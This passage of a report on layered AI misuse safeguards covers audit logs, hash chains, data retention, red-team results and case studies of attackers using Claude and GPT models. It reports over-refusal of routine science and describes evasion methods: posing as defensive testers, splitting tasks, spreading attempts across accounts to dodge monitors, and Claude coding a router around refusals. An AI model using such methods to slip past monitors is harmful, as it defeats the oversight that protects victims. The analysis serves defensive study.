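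Anthropic also advises deployers to store an ID with each API call so that they can later find specific content in their own systems. If the provider keeps the same ID, investigators can match the two companies' logs. Neither log should contain passwords or access tokens. PocketOS's agent found the token it used in an unrelated file, and tokens would be much easier to find in a log that held many of them.

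### Making changes visible

An employee who helped the fraudster would have a good reason to alter this record. Write-once storage makes that harder by blocking changes and deletions until a set date. Because the software can't update an earlier entry, it has to write the proposal, the decision and the result as separate entries with a shared case number.

Access rights should also be separate. The payment software can add entries but not remove them, investigators can read entries but not write them, and the agent can neither read nor write them. Providers need similar controls on their own staff. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company logs every time a reviewer opens a retained conversation, and the reviewer cannot suppress or modify that log. Microsoft limits its reviewers to flagged content and suspicious patterns of use. They look up individual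 requests by ID on secured workstations after a manager approves access.

A hash chain helps reveal changes that get past these controls. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and the same text always gives the same fingerprint. In a chain, each entry's fingerprint is computed from its own text and the previous entry's fingerprint.

In a toy version, each entry has a number. To compute an entry's fingerprint, we multiply the previous entry's fingerprint by 7, add the new entry's number, and keep the last three digits. For the first entry, we use 0 as the previous fingerprint.

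| Entry | Number | Calculation | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes $4,200 to $420 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes to pay $4,200 | 4200 | 7 × 0 + 4200 = 4200 | 200 | 420 |
| Approver rejects (code 2) | 2 | 7 × 200 + 2 = 1402 | 402 | 942 |
| Software sends $0 | 0 | 7 × 402 + 0 = 2814 | 814 | 594 |

If the employee changes only the amount, the first entry no longer matches its stored fingerprint of 200. If he corrects that fingerprint to 420, the second entry no longer matches its own fingerprint. He then has to recalculate every later fingerprint, and the chain ends in 594 instead of 814.

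The toy function would be useless in practice, because $14,200 gives the same fingerprint as $4,200. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a fingerprint of 256 binary digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one.

### What a chain cannot prove

A recalculated chain is consistent, so someone else must hold a copy of the 814 that the employee can't alter. The firm could send its latest fingerprint to an auditor every hour. The employee could then rewrite only the entries made since the last copy without detection. The outside copy also exposes a deletion from the end of the log, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain.

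Even then, the chain doesn't prove that every event was logged. If the employee switches off the logging software, makes a payment and switches it back on, every fingerprint will still match. The chain also doesn't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the clock was right.

The firm can find missing entries only by comparing the log with a record it doesn't control, such as its bank statement or the provider's count of API requests. It can also program the payment software to make a payment only after writing a log entry. All payments then stop when the log breaks down, which is annoying but probably right for actions that nobody can undo.

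### Using logs to explain an alert

Ordinary security software can show that a program started, a file changed or a computer tried to reach a website. OpenAI found that, with such records, its security staff still had to work out why its coding agent, Codex, had done something or what the user had intended.

Codex can export a log of users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results, and the network connections that its proxy allowed or blocked. When security software raises an alert about Codex, a separate triage agent reads this log. It starts from the user's original request and examines what Codex did, who approved it and whether a network rule intervened. It gives its analysis to the security team, who decide whether Codex behaved as expected, made a harmless mistake or did something that needs escalation.

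Suppose the security software raises an alert because Codex tried to contact an unfamiliar website. It would raise the same alert whether the developer had asked for a software library from that site or the address first appeared in a file Codex had just read. The team can close the case in a minute if the developer asked for the library, but if the address came from the file, someone may have planted it there.

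Because the log includes tool results, the triage agent may also read the planted text, and an attacker could try to deceive both the agent and Codex. The human review at the end is a sensible precaution. A company that leaves prompts out of its Codex logs to protect its staff's privacy loses much of the benefit, because the prompt is the best evidence of what the user wanted.

OpenAI doesn't say how much time the logs save or how often the triage agent is right. A company could measure both by staging incidents and giving some investigators the full Codex log and others only the ordinary security records. Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs is good evidence that stored records can reveal break-ins the victims missed, but it doesn't show whether better logs would have revealed them sooner.

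OpenAI also uses the logs to see how often the sandbox blocks Codex or prompts for approval. This could help a company find rules that often interrupt people but give them little protection.

### How long four companies keep conversations

Retention depends on the product as well as the company. OpenAI has a general limit for its API, while Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and *How long do you store my data?* give separate periods for flagged conversations. Google has one rule for the Gemini API and lists the rules for its cloud customers in Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

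| Service | Ordinary prompts and answers | Flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days for abuse monitoring | Longer if the law requires it or to protect OpenAI's services or other people |
| Anthropic API | Deleted within 30 days; Fable and Mythos models require 30 days' storage | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years |
| Claude consumer apps | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years |
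| Gemini API | 55 days | No separate period given |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Not logged for abuse monitoring | Prompts up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" from other companies | Up to 30 days | No separate period given |
| Microsoft Azure | Not stored for automated abuse review | Stored for human review; no period given |

These are the default rules, and many products have exceptions. Some features of OpenAI's API, for example, store a conversation until the customer deletes it. Anthropic may keep de-identified copies of chats from Claude's consumer apps for up to five years if the user allows training on them.

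Retention rules also change. In August 2025, Google kept flagged cloud prompts for up to 30 days; the limit is now 90 days. Simon (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, noticed that Microsoft had removed a sentence limiting storage to 30 days, and asked whether the limit still applied.

A 30-day log would be enough to connect the three weeks of requests from the man with the coding assistant, but not if he waited five weeks between steps. In the Tumbler Ridge case, eight months passed between the ban and the attack, so investigators would have found nothing in a 30-day log unless the company had saved the flagged conversations separately.

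Anthropic's longer periods for flagged content solve that problem, but after two years the conversation may be gone while the classifier score remains for five more. Nobody can then check whether the score was a false positive. A provider that counts an old score against a user should keep enough evidence for the user to challenge it, or discard the score when it discards the conversation.

An employer can keep a far longer record of its staff's use of Claude than Anthropic needs for its own monitoring. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, its Compliance API gives organisations an activity feed that goes back six years. By default, it also stores transcripts of coding sessions on employees' computers for six years.

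### What zero data retention leaves out

Banks, hospitals and law firms often want zero data retention because they have legal duties to protect what their clients tell them. Individuals generally can't get it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's version doesn't cover its Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, and Anthropic excludes its consumer plans too.

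Zero data retention has exceptions, even for businesses. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic may keep any flagged conversation for up to two years. For one specialised Gemini model, Google Cloud stores logs for up to 30 days inside the customer's own environment. Google counts this as meeting zero-retention standards if the customer has a negotiated master agreement, because Google's staff can't review the logs.

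A customer can also lose the protection by using certain features. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists several that a customer must avoid or switch off. One of them, which bases answers on Google Search, stores queries for up to three days, and the customer can't disable this.

When a monitor discards each conversation, the main loss for oversight is that the provider can no longer connect separate requests. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another.

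Stolen passwords are hard to detect for the same reason. Each of a thief's requests may look harmless on its own and stand out only when compared with what the real employee normally does. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that some of the misuse the company has seen involved stolen business credentials.

Errors also become harder to correct. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate for customers with human review switched off. When OpenAI can't tell a zero-retention customer why its monitor for unauthorised actions stopped an agent, the customer's own log may contain the full conversation but not the monitor's reasons.

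Storing more data wouldn't let that monitor join API requests that lack a conversation identifier. Whether requests include one depends on how the deployer's software sends them. The monitor also doesn't cover Astra at all in Chat Completions, an interface in which the model can't reason and use tools at the same time.

### Keeping the log on the customer's side

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including for business customers who had zero data retention with earlier models. In a risk report two months later, it predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and might harm its business. It considered the rule essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests.

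OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which keeps conversations on the customer's own servers, or on OpenAI's servers under an encryption key that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related conversations. If they find one, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the problem but not what anyone wrote. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to show OpenAI the conversation, for example to appeal a suspension.

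In September Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. A business keeps the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own keys, while Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic. The software sends its flags to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the system will arrive in phases from autumn 2026. Until then, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their internal business applications.

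That interim arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier view that retention was essential. The company's real-time classifiers still check each request, but the 30-day rule was meant to catch attacks spread across many requests. Restricting the exemption to selected customers reduces the risk, though it protects less against someone who has stolen one of their passwords.

The two companies now disagree more about who should hold conversations than about whether to store them. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. He adds that OpenAI's system is not a forensic record, and that zero data retention shifts investigation to the customer.

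This works well if the customer is honest and has a capable security team. A bank can investigate a stolen password better than Anthropic can, because it can ask the employee. But a small company may have nobody to read the alert, and if the customer is the attacker, they receive the alert and hold the evidence.

In severe cases, OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention for particular models after notifying the customer in writing, then store and review the conversations its classifiers flag. This lets it investigate later conversations, but it can't recover earlier ones that weren't stored.

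With a hash chain, the provider could regularly receive the latest fingerprint of the log in the customer's storage without receiving any conversations. If the customer later offered the log as evidence in an appeal, the provider could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had edited it since. The customer could still refuse to hand over the log.

### The EU's six-month minimum

The EU will soon require some companies to keep logs. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system performs in use.

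The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The last item makes it possible to check whether two people confirmed the match, as the Act's human oversight rules generally require.

Under Article 19 of the EU AI Act, the company that sells a high-risk system must keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on the organisation that uses the system. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can set a different period.

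These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Six months is longer than any of the ordinary API limits above. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model therefore can't rely on the provider's copy and will have to keep its own log. Article 12 requires records of events but doesn't explicitly require the full text of every conversation, so the company could keep the text for a shorter time.

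### The case for deleting

Any stored conversation can leak, and a court can order a company to keep it for reasons unrelated to safety. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers, who were suing OpenAI over copyright, wanted the chats as possible evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles.

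OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises to users, but a district judge upheld it in June. The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI resumed its normal deletion practices. It still had to keep some of the data already preserved.

The order didn't affect business customers with zero data retention, because there was nothing to preserve. A person who had asked ChatGPT about an illness and then deleted the chat had no such protection. This is a strong argument for short retention, since a company that stores data can't reliably promise to delete it later.

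The amount of private text a provider holds depends heavily on what it keeps. The provider in the earlier example has 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful. It would hold 300 million conversations if it stored everything for 30 days, but about 428,000 if it stored only the 586 a day that both stages of monitoring flag, and kept those for two years. Roughly 365,000 of those would still be harmless, so the users who wrote them have a good claim to early deletion once a reviewer clears the conversations.

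A provider that kept only flagged conversations would lose the ones its monitor missed, and couldn't search them when it learned of a new kind of attack. It seems reasonable to keep all conversations for a month or so, those involving confirmed misuse for much longer, and bare records of bans and approvals for at least as long as someone can appeal.

The operator can delete a conversation without breaking the hash chain if the conversation is stored separately and the chain contains only its fingerprint. Someone might still work out a short deleted message, such as "yes", by comparing its fingerprint with those of likely messages. To prevent this, the software should add a long random number to each message before calculating its fingerprint, and delete the number along with the message.

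## How much protection do the layers give together?

Every control described so far lets some misuse through, so operators use several and hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose an attack has to get past three safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are unrelated, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%).

But suppose the second and third safeguards each miss half of the attacks that reach them. Then 25 in 1,000 get through (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%), which is 25 times as many. A provider that tested each safeguard separately might not notice the difference, because each one could still miss 10% of all attacks.

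Adding safeguards can also block more harmless requests. If each of the three wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, and any of them can stop an answer, together they block up to 3%. The total is lower if they wrongly block the same requests, so overlap between safeguards helps honest users as well as attackers.

### Why safeguards miss the same attacks

Some attacks are harder to recognise than others. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attacks are well disguised, and every safeguard misses 90% of those but only 5.8% of the other 950. Each safeguard still misses 10% of attacks overall.

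| | Disguised attacks remaining | Other attacks remaining | Share missed of those that arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 950 | |
| After the first safeguard | 45 | 55 | 10% |
| After the second | 40.5 | 3.2 | 44% |
| After the third | 36.5 | 0.2 | 84% |

About 37 attacks get through instead of one. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would stop only about four of them, whereas one that caught 90% of disguised attacks would stop about 33. A provider therefore gains more by adding a safeguard that works differently than by duplicating one it already has.

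Safeguards can also share a weakness because they come from the same company. If a provider uses one written policy to train both the model's refusals and its classifiers, a danger missing from the policy may get past both. Attackers make this worse by repeating whatever worked before, so real attacks may include more difficult cases than a test set does.

OpenAI tries to reduce the overlap. It says in the GPT-6 Astra card that it trains the model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers and offline measures, to "decorrelate" them. This is sensible, since two systems trained on the same examples may well end up with the same gaps. But the company doesn't report how many attacks get past both, so how well this works is unclear. In cybersecurity, its checks on prompts and on answers missed mostly the same cases.

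Checks on accounts may overlap less with checks on content because they use different evidence. Careful wording can make a request look innocent, but it doesn't hide that the same account has made 40 similar requests.

### Ten attempts on one account

If a monitor has a 20% chance of flagging each harmful attempt, the chance that it flags at least one of ten is 89% (1 − 0.8^10). Spreading the attempts across ten accounts doesn't lower that chance, but it can keep the flags from accumulating on any one account.

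This matters because a single flag is weak evidence. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. An innocent person who makes ten requests then has a 9.6% chance of at least one flag, but only a 0.4% chance of two or more. The attacker is about nine times as likely as the innocent person to get at least one flag, and nearly 150 times as likely to get two or more. The gap is smaller for users who repeatedly trigger false alarms, such as penetration testers.

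| How the attacker spreads ten attempts | Chance of at least one flag | Chance that one account gets two or more |
|---|---|---|
| All on one account | 89% | 62% |
| Two on each of five accounts | 89% | 18% |
| One on each of ten accounts | 89% | 0% |

The five accounts could also be at five different providers. Each provider would then see two attempts and have little reason to suspect a campaign.

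Attackers do divide their work like this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian user who built spying software with free Claude accounts under 16 separate organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when he broke the work into pieces and spread them over later sessions.

A provider that manages to link the accounts can combine their flags, but linking them does not help if the first attempt is enough to cause the harm.

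### Tests of GPT-6 Astra's combined safeguards

SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra's safeguards as a whole. Its BioTIER benchmark includes high-risk requests that a system should refuse and harmless ones it should answer. A refusal can be a block by the provider's software or an answer that a panel of models judges to contain no real help.

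| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Allowed harmless requests | 99% | 95.3% |

The newer system answered 17.1% of risky requests, down from 33.8%, but refused 4.7% of harmless ones, up from 1%. If a provider received 100 risky and 100,000 harmless biology requests a day, these rates would mean refusing about 17 more of the risky requests and 3,700 more of the harmless ones. Many people would accept that if one of the 17 answers could help to start an epidemic, but 3,700 is a lot of extra refusals if most of those answers contain textbook material.

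The benchmark doesn't show which is closer to the truth. According to SecureBio, the answers GPT-5.6 Sol gave when it didn't refuse varied a lot in risk. Other systems have also done better than Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the best refused over 90% of high-risk prompts.

OpenAI's own figures look much better, but they also show why multiplying results from different tests is risky. In one set of high-risk biology jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules), Astra resisted 97.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8%. In a separate test, the monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of harmful biology cases. Multiplying Astra's miss rate by the monitor's (2.7% × 5.2%) suggests that only 0.14% of dangerous requests would succeed, but SecureBio's figure is 17.1%, about 120 times higher.

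The gap may come partly from the layers missing the same requests and partly from disagreement over what to refuse, because OpenAI's policy may allow some requests that SecureBio would block. SecureBio and OpenAI also used different prompts. None of these figures measures the share of real users' misuse that succeeds, because real users write different prompts from those in either test.

LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports another outside test, in which the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse routine science more often than requests with a hidden biological risk. This could happen if several layers flag alarming subjects and none of them identifies the purpose of the work. Adding more layers of that sort would block more scientists without stopping a careful attacker.

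### What the red teams found

OpenAI began its own red-teaming of Astra with known jailbreaks and found no material loss of protection. Previously reported cybersecurity jailbreaks, and systematic variations on them, produced no successful attacks on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working exploits.

OpenAI's searches for new techniques found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. The company added protections against these jailbreaks and was still testing the protections when it published the card. One part of the automated testing used about 200,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 23 years on a single GPU. In much of the internal testing, the testers had an advantage over ordinary attackers because they could read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies.

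Four private companies then tested the same safeguards. They had more access than ordinary users and could see which stage had blocked an attempt. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which considered how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocked and how much it weakened the model's abilities.

That is encouraging, but OpenAI's own searches had shown that new jailbreaks existed, so the companies' failure to find a serious one doesn't mean there were none left. OpenAI also doesn't say how many attempts the companies made. Even 300 failures in a row would be consistent with a success rate of 1%, and a determined attacker could make 300 attempts. OpenAI thinks any model of this kind probably has some jailbreaks that work across many different requests, and it aims to make them slow and difficult to find.

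### How a perfect score hid a broken layer

A test of the whole system can give a perfect score even when one layer has almost stopped working. This happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests with the safeguards switched on and off separately. One benchmark asked the model to help get dangerous DNA orders past DNA manufacturers' checks.

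With OpenAI's full safeguards on, the system refused every request. With the biology classifiers off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1%, whereas earlier models had refused 100% in the same condition. Nearly all the protection had therefore come from the classifiers. The model sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one before helping. This lowered the direct risk, but someone could still have applied its help to a dangerous sequence.

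SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October and reported its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even with the classifiers off. Users with full safeguards would have seen the same refusals before and after the update, but it would have mattered if an attacker had found a way around the classifiers, or if OpenAI had switched them off for a member of a trusted access programme whose account was later stolen.

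Outsiders can rarely run this kind of test, because they can't switch off a provider's safeguards. In one GPT-5.5 set-up, LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* asked an agent to judge whether to accept or refuse biology tasks. The system refused 60% of the routine tasks. An API filter blocked 40% of them before the model could decide, and the model refused another 20%. These figures don't show how many of the blocked tasks the model would also have refused, which is the overlap between the two layers.

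It would help if providers published results for each layer alone and for all of them together, on the same set of requests. Anyone could then calculate how much each layer adds. The tests also need repeating for every new model, since one layer of GPT-6.2 Astra nearly disappeared unintentionally between versions.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins and estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

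The attackers got past Claude's refusals by telling Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm, and by giving it small tasks that each looked acceptable alone. Anthropic says the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, but doesn't name the monitor responsible. At its peak the group was making thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Only a system that looks at many requests together can detect that pattern.

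The alert came after the campaign had begun. Anthropic doesn't give a start date or say which break-ins happened before it noticed, so outsiders can't work out how long the attackers went undetected.

Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it identified them, so some accounts may have stayed open for part of that time. It also notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The investigators used Claude to go through the large amount of data. This was possible only because records of the activity existed. Anthropic later improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began building prototypes of a system to give earlier warning.

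The attackers had their own human approval step. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. People also decided whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. These approvals gave the attackers control over their agent but did not protect the victims, which shows the problem with asking the user to confirm an action when the user is the attacker.

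The model's mistakes also slowed the campaign. Claude sometimes gave the attackers passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so they had to check its results. A provider shouldn't count on this as a safeguard, because newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

### Virus research and the platform behind it

In the second case, in May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier immediately blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could make it spread more easily and escape the immune system. Such research can help develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic was more concerned because the work was planned for a military research institute.

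The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with these requests, but Anthropic still investigated and found a platform that let dozens of life scientists use AI models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform used a zero data retention service, which hid the scientists' conversations. The investigation may have depended on carelessness by the platform's developers, who did some of their own work through accounts outside that service.

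Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that hid the users' location, and notified government authorities and the other affected AI companies. The operator returned within days and was developing the platform under new identities within weeks. Its customers still reached Claude through companies with zero data retention.

The platform also began sending biology requests to other companies' models that were more likely to answer them. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer described it as a way to deal with excessive refusals. The chikungunya research also continued, despite the classifier's block on the first request and the bans, and Claude helped edit its results.

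Anthropic's report describes four other biology cases, and its classifiers were less successful in most of them.

| Research | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models, which exchanged thousands of messages with the researcher over several weeks |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Let Opus 5 draft a whole grant application in about an hour |
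| A collection of animal venoms, and software to optimise them | Left the work largely unimpeded |
| Redesigning toxins | Left the work largely unimpeded |

The last two results were deliberate. Anthropic designed the classifier to keep novices from making known biological weapons, but these were skilled researchers studying new compounds with possible medical uses. The company banned their accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions, which is much easier to establish than a plan to cause harm. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biology help is through programmes for trusted users.

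The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release. He called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Anthropic is more cautious and doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It withholds their names, countries and exact methods, which protects people who may be innocent but prevents anyone else from checking its judgement. The word "blocked" in the headline overstates what happened, because several of the projects received substantial help.

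A stricter classifier would have caught more of this work, but it would also have hindered ordinary scientists. Anthropic took a similar approach when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

### Sharing signals between providers

One provider's ban may achieve little, because the platform in the chikungunya case could already send refused requests elsewhere. Another operation in the same report, run by a Chinese studio, used several providers at once. The studio had more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people, and at least 25,000 users talked to them during two weeks in April 2026. Other companies' models suggested replies for hired workers and produced pictures. No single provider could see the whole fraud, and Anthropic could not recognise it from any one conversation because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion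 app.

In the earlier calculation, an attacker who makes two attempts at each of five providers has an 18% chance of being flagged twice by the same provider. If the providers could combine their flags, the chance of at least two flags in total would be 62%.

Anthropic shared its findings with other AI companies in both the dating and chikungunya cases. Such sharing happens after an investigation, when the attackers may have been active for weeks, and a permanent exchange could be faster. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance announced plans for one, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). A month earlier, *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) had argued for an "AI threat fusion center". OpenAI is also working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which would help a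 provider judge how urgently to act on a competitor's warning. No published evidence yet shows that any of these plans has reduced misuse.

Providers already use shared information to find known child abuse images. Text is harder to match because an attacker can word the same request in many ways. Details of the attacker's servers, payment methods or software may be more useful until the attacker changes them.

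Sharing the names of suspects is riskier. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. If it had reported those accounts to every other large provider, some of the innocent people behind them could have lost access to all the leading models. Each company might also treat the others' bans as independent evidence when they all came from one mistake. A company that receives a shared warning should therefore monitor the suspect more closely, and impose a ban only if it finds evidence of its own. The provider that sent the warning should also have to tell the others when an appeal succeeds.

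### Why nobody can calculate the total

Estimating how much misuse the layers stop requires knowing how much there is, and Anthropic publishes no estimate of the misuse it misses. Its case reports include only campaigns that someone noticed. The company also says that it chose its most notable and novel cases, and that they aren't typical. How often each layer succeeded in these cases is therefore a poor guide to how often it succeeds in general.

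Providers also decide which successes and failures to describe. They have good reasons to withhold details that would help attackers, but they have a commercial interest in publishing cases that end with a ban. Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting that the operator of the chikungunya platform came back within days.

Investigators can estimate hidden misuse by searching for it with two different methods and comparing the results, as biologists do to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose classifiers find 80 malicious accounts, investigators working separately find 50, and 20 are on both lists. The classifiers caught 20 of the investigators' 50 accounts, or 40%. If they also caught about 40% of all malicious accounts, there are probably about 200 in total, of which the two methods together found 110 and missed about 90.

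This works only if the two methods miss different things. If both tend to find careless attackers, too many accounts will appear on both lists and the estimate will be too low, though still useful as a rough minimum. Anthropic did something like the second search when it went through 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, but doesn't say how many of the worrying ones its monitors had already flagged.

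There also appears to be no published controlled or before-and-after study of a complete graduated system, with monitors, restrictions, bans and logs working together. SecureBio's before-and-after comparison of two OpenAI models tested refusals and blocks, but both the model and its safeguards changed, and no account in the test faced a warning or a ban. Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented an incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But OpenAI was testing a known case and has a strong interest in the result.

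To run a better study, a provider could pay testers to pursue a harmless substitute for an attack over several weeks, using ordinary accounts and without telling its monitoring staff. It could then record how much help each tester got before being detected, which layer detected them first, and how soon a banned tester returned. The provider could also measure how much protection some steps add by switching them off for a random half of the testers. The testers would probably be less skilled and less motivated than a state-sponsored group, so the results would overstate the protection against the most dangerous attackers.
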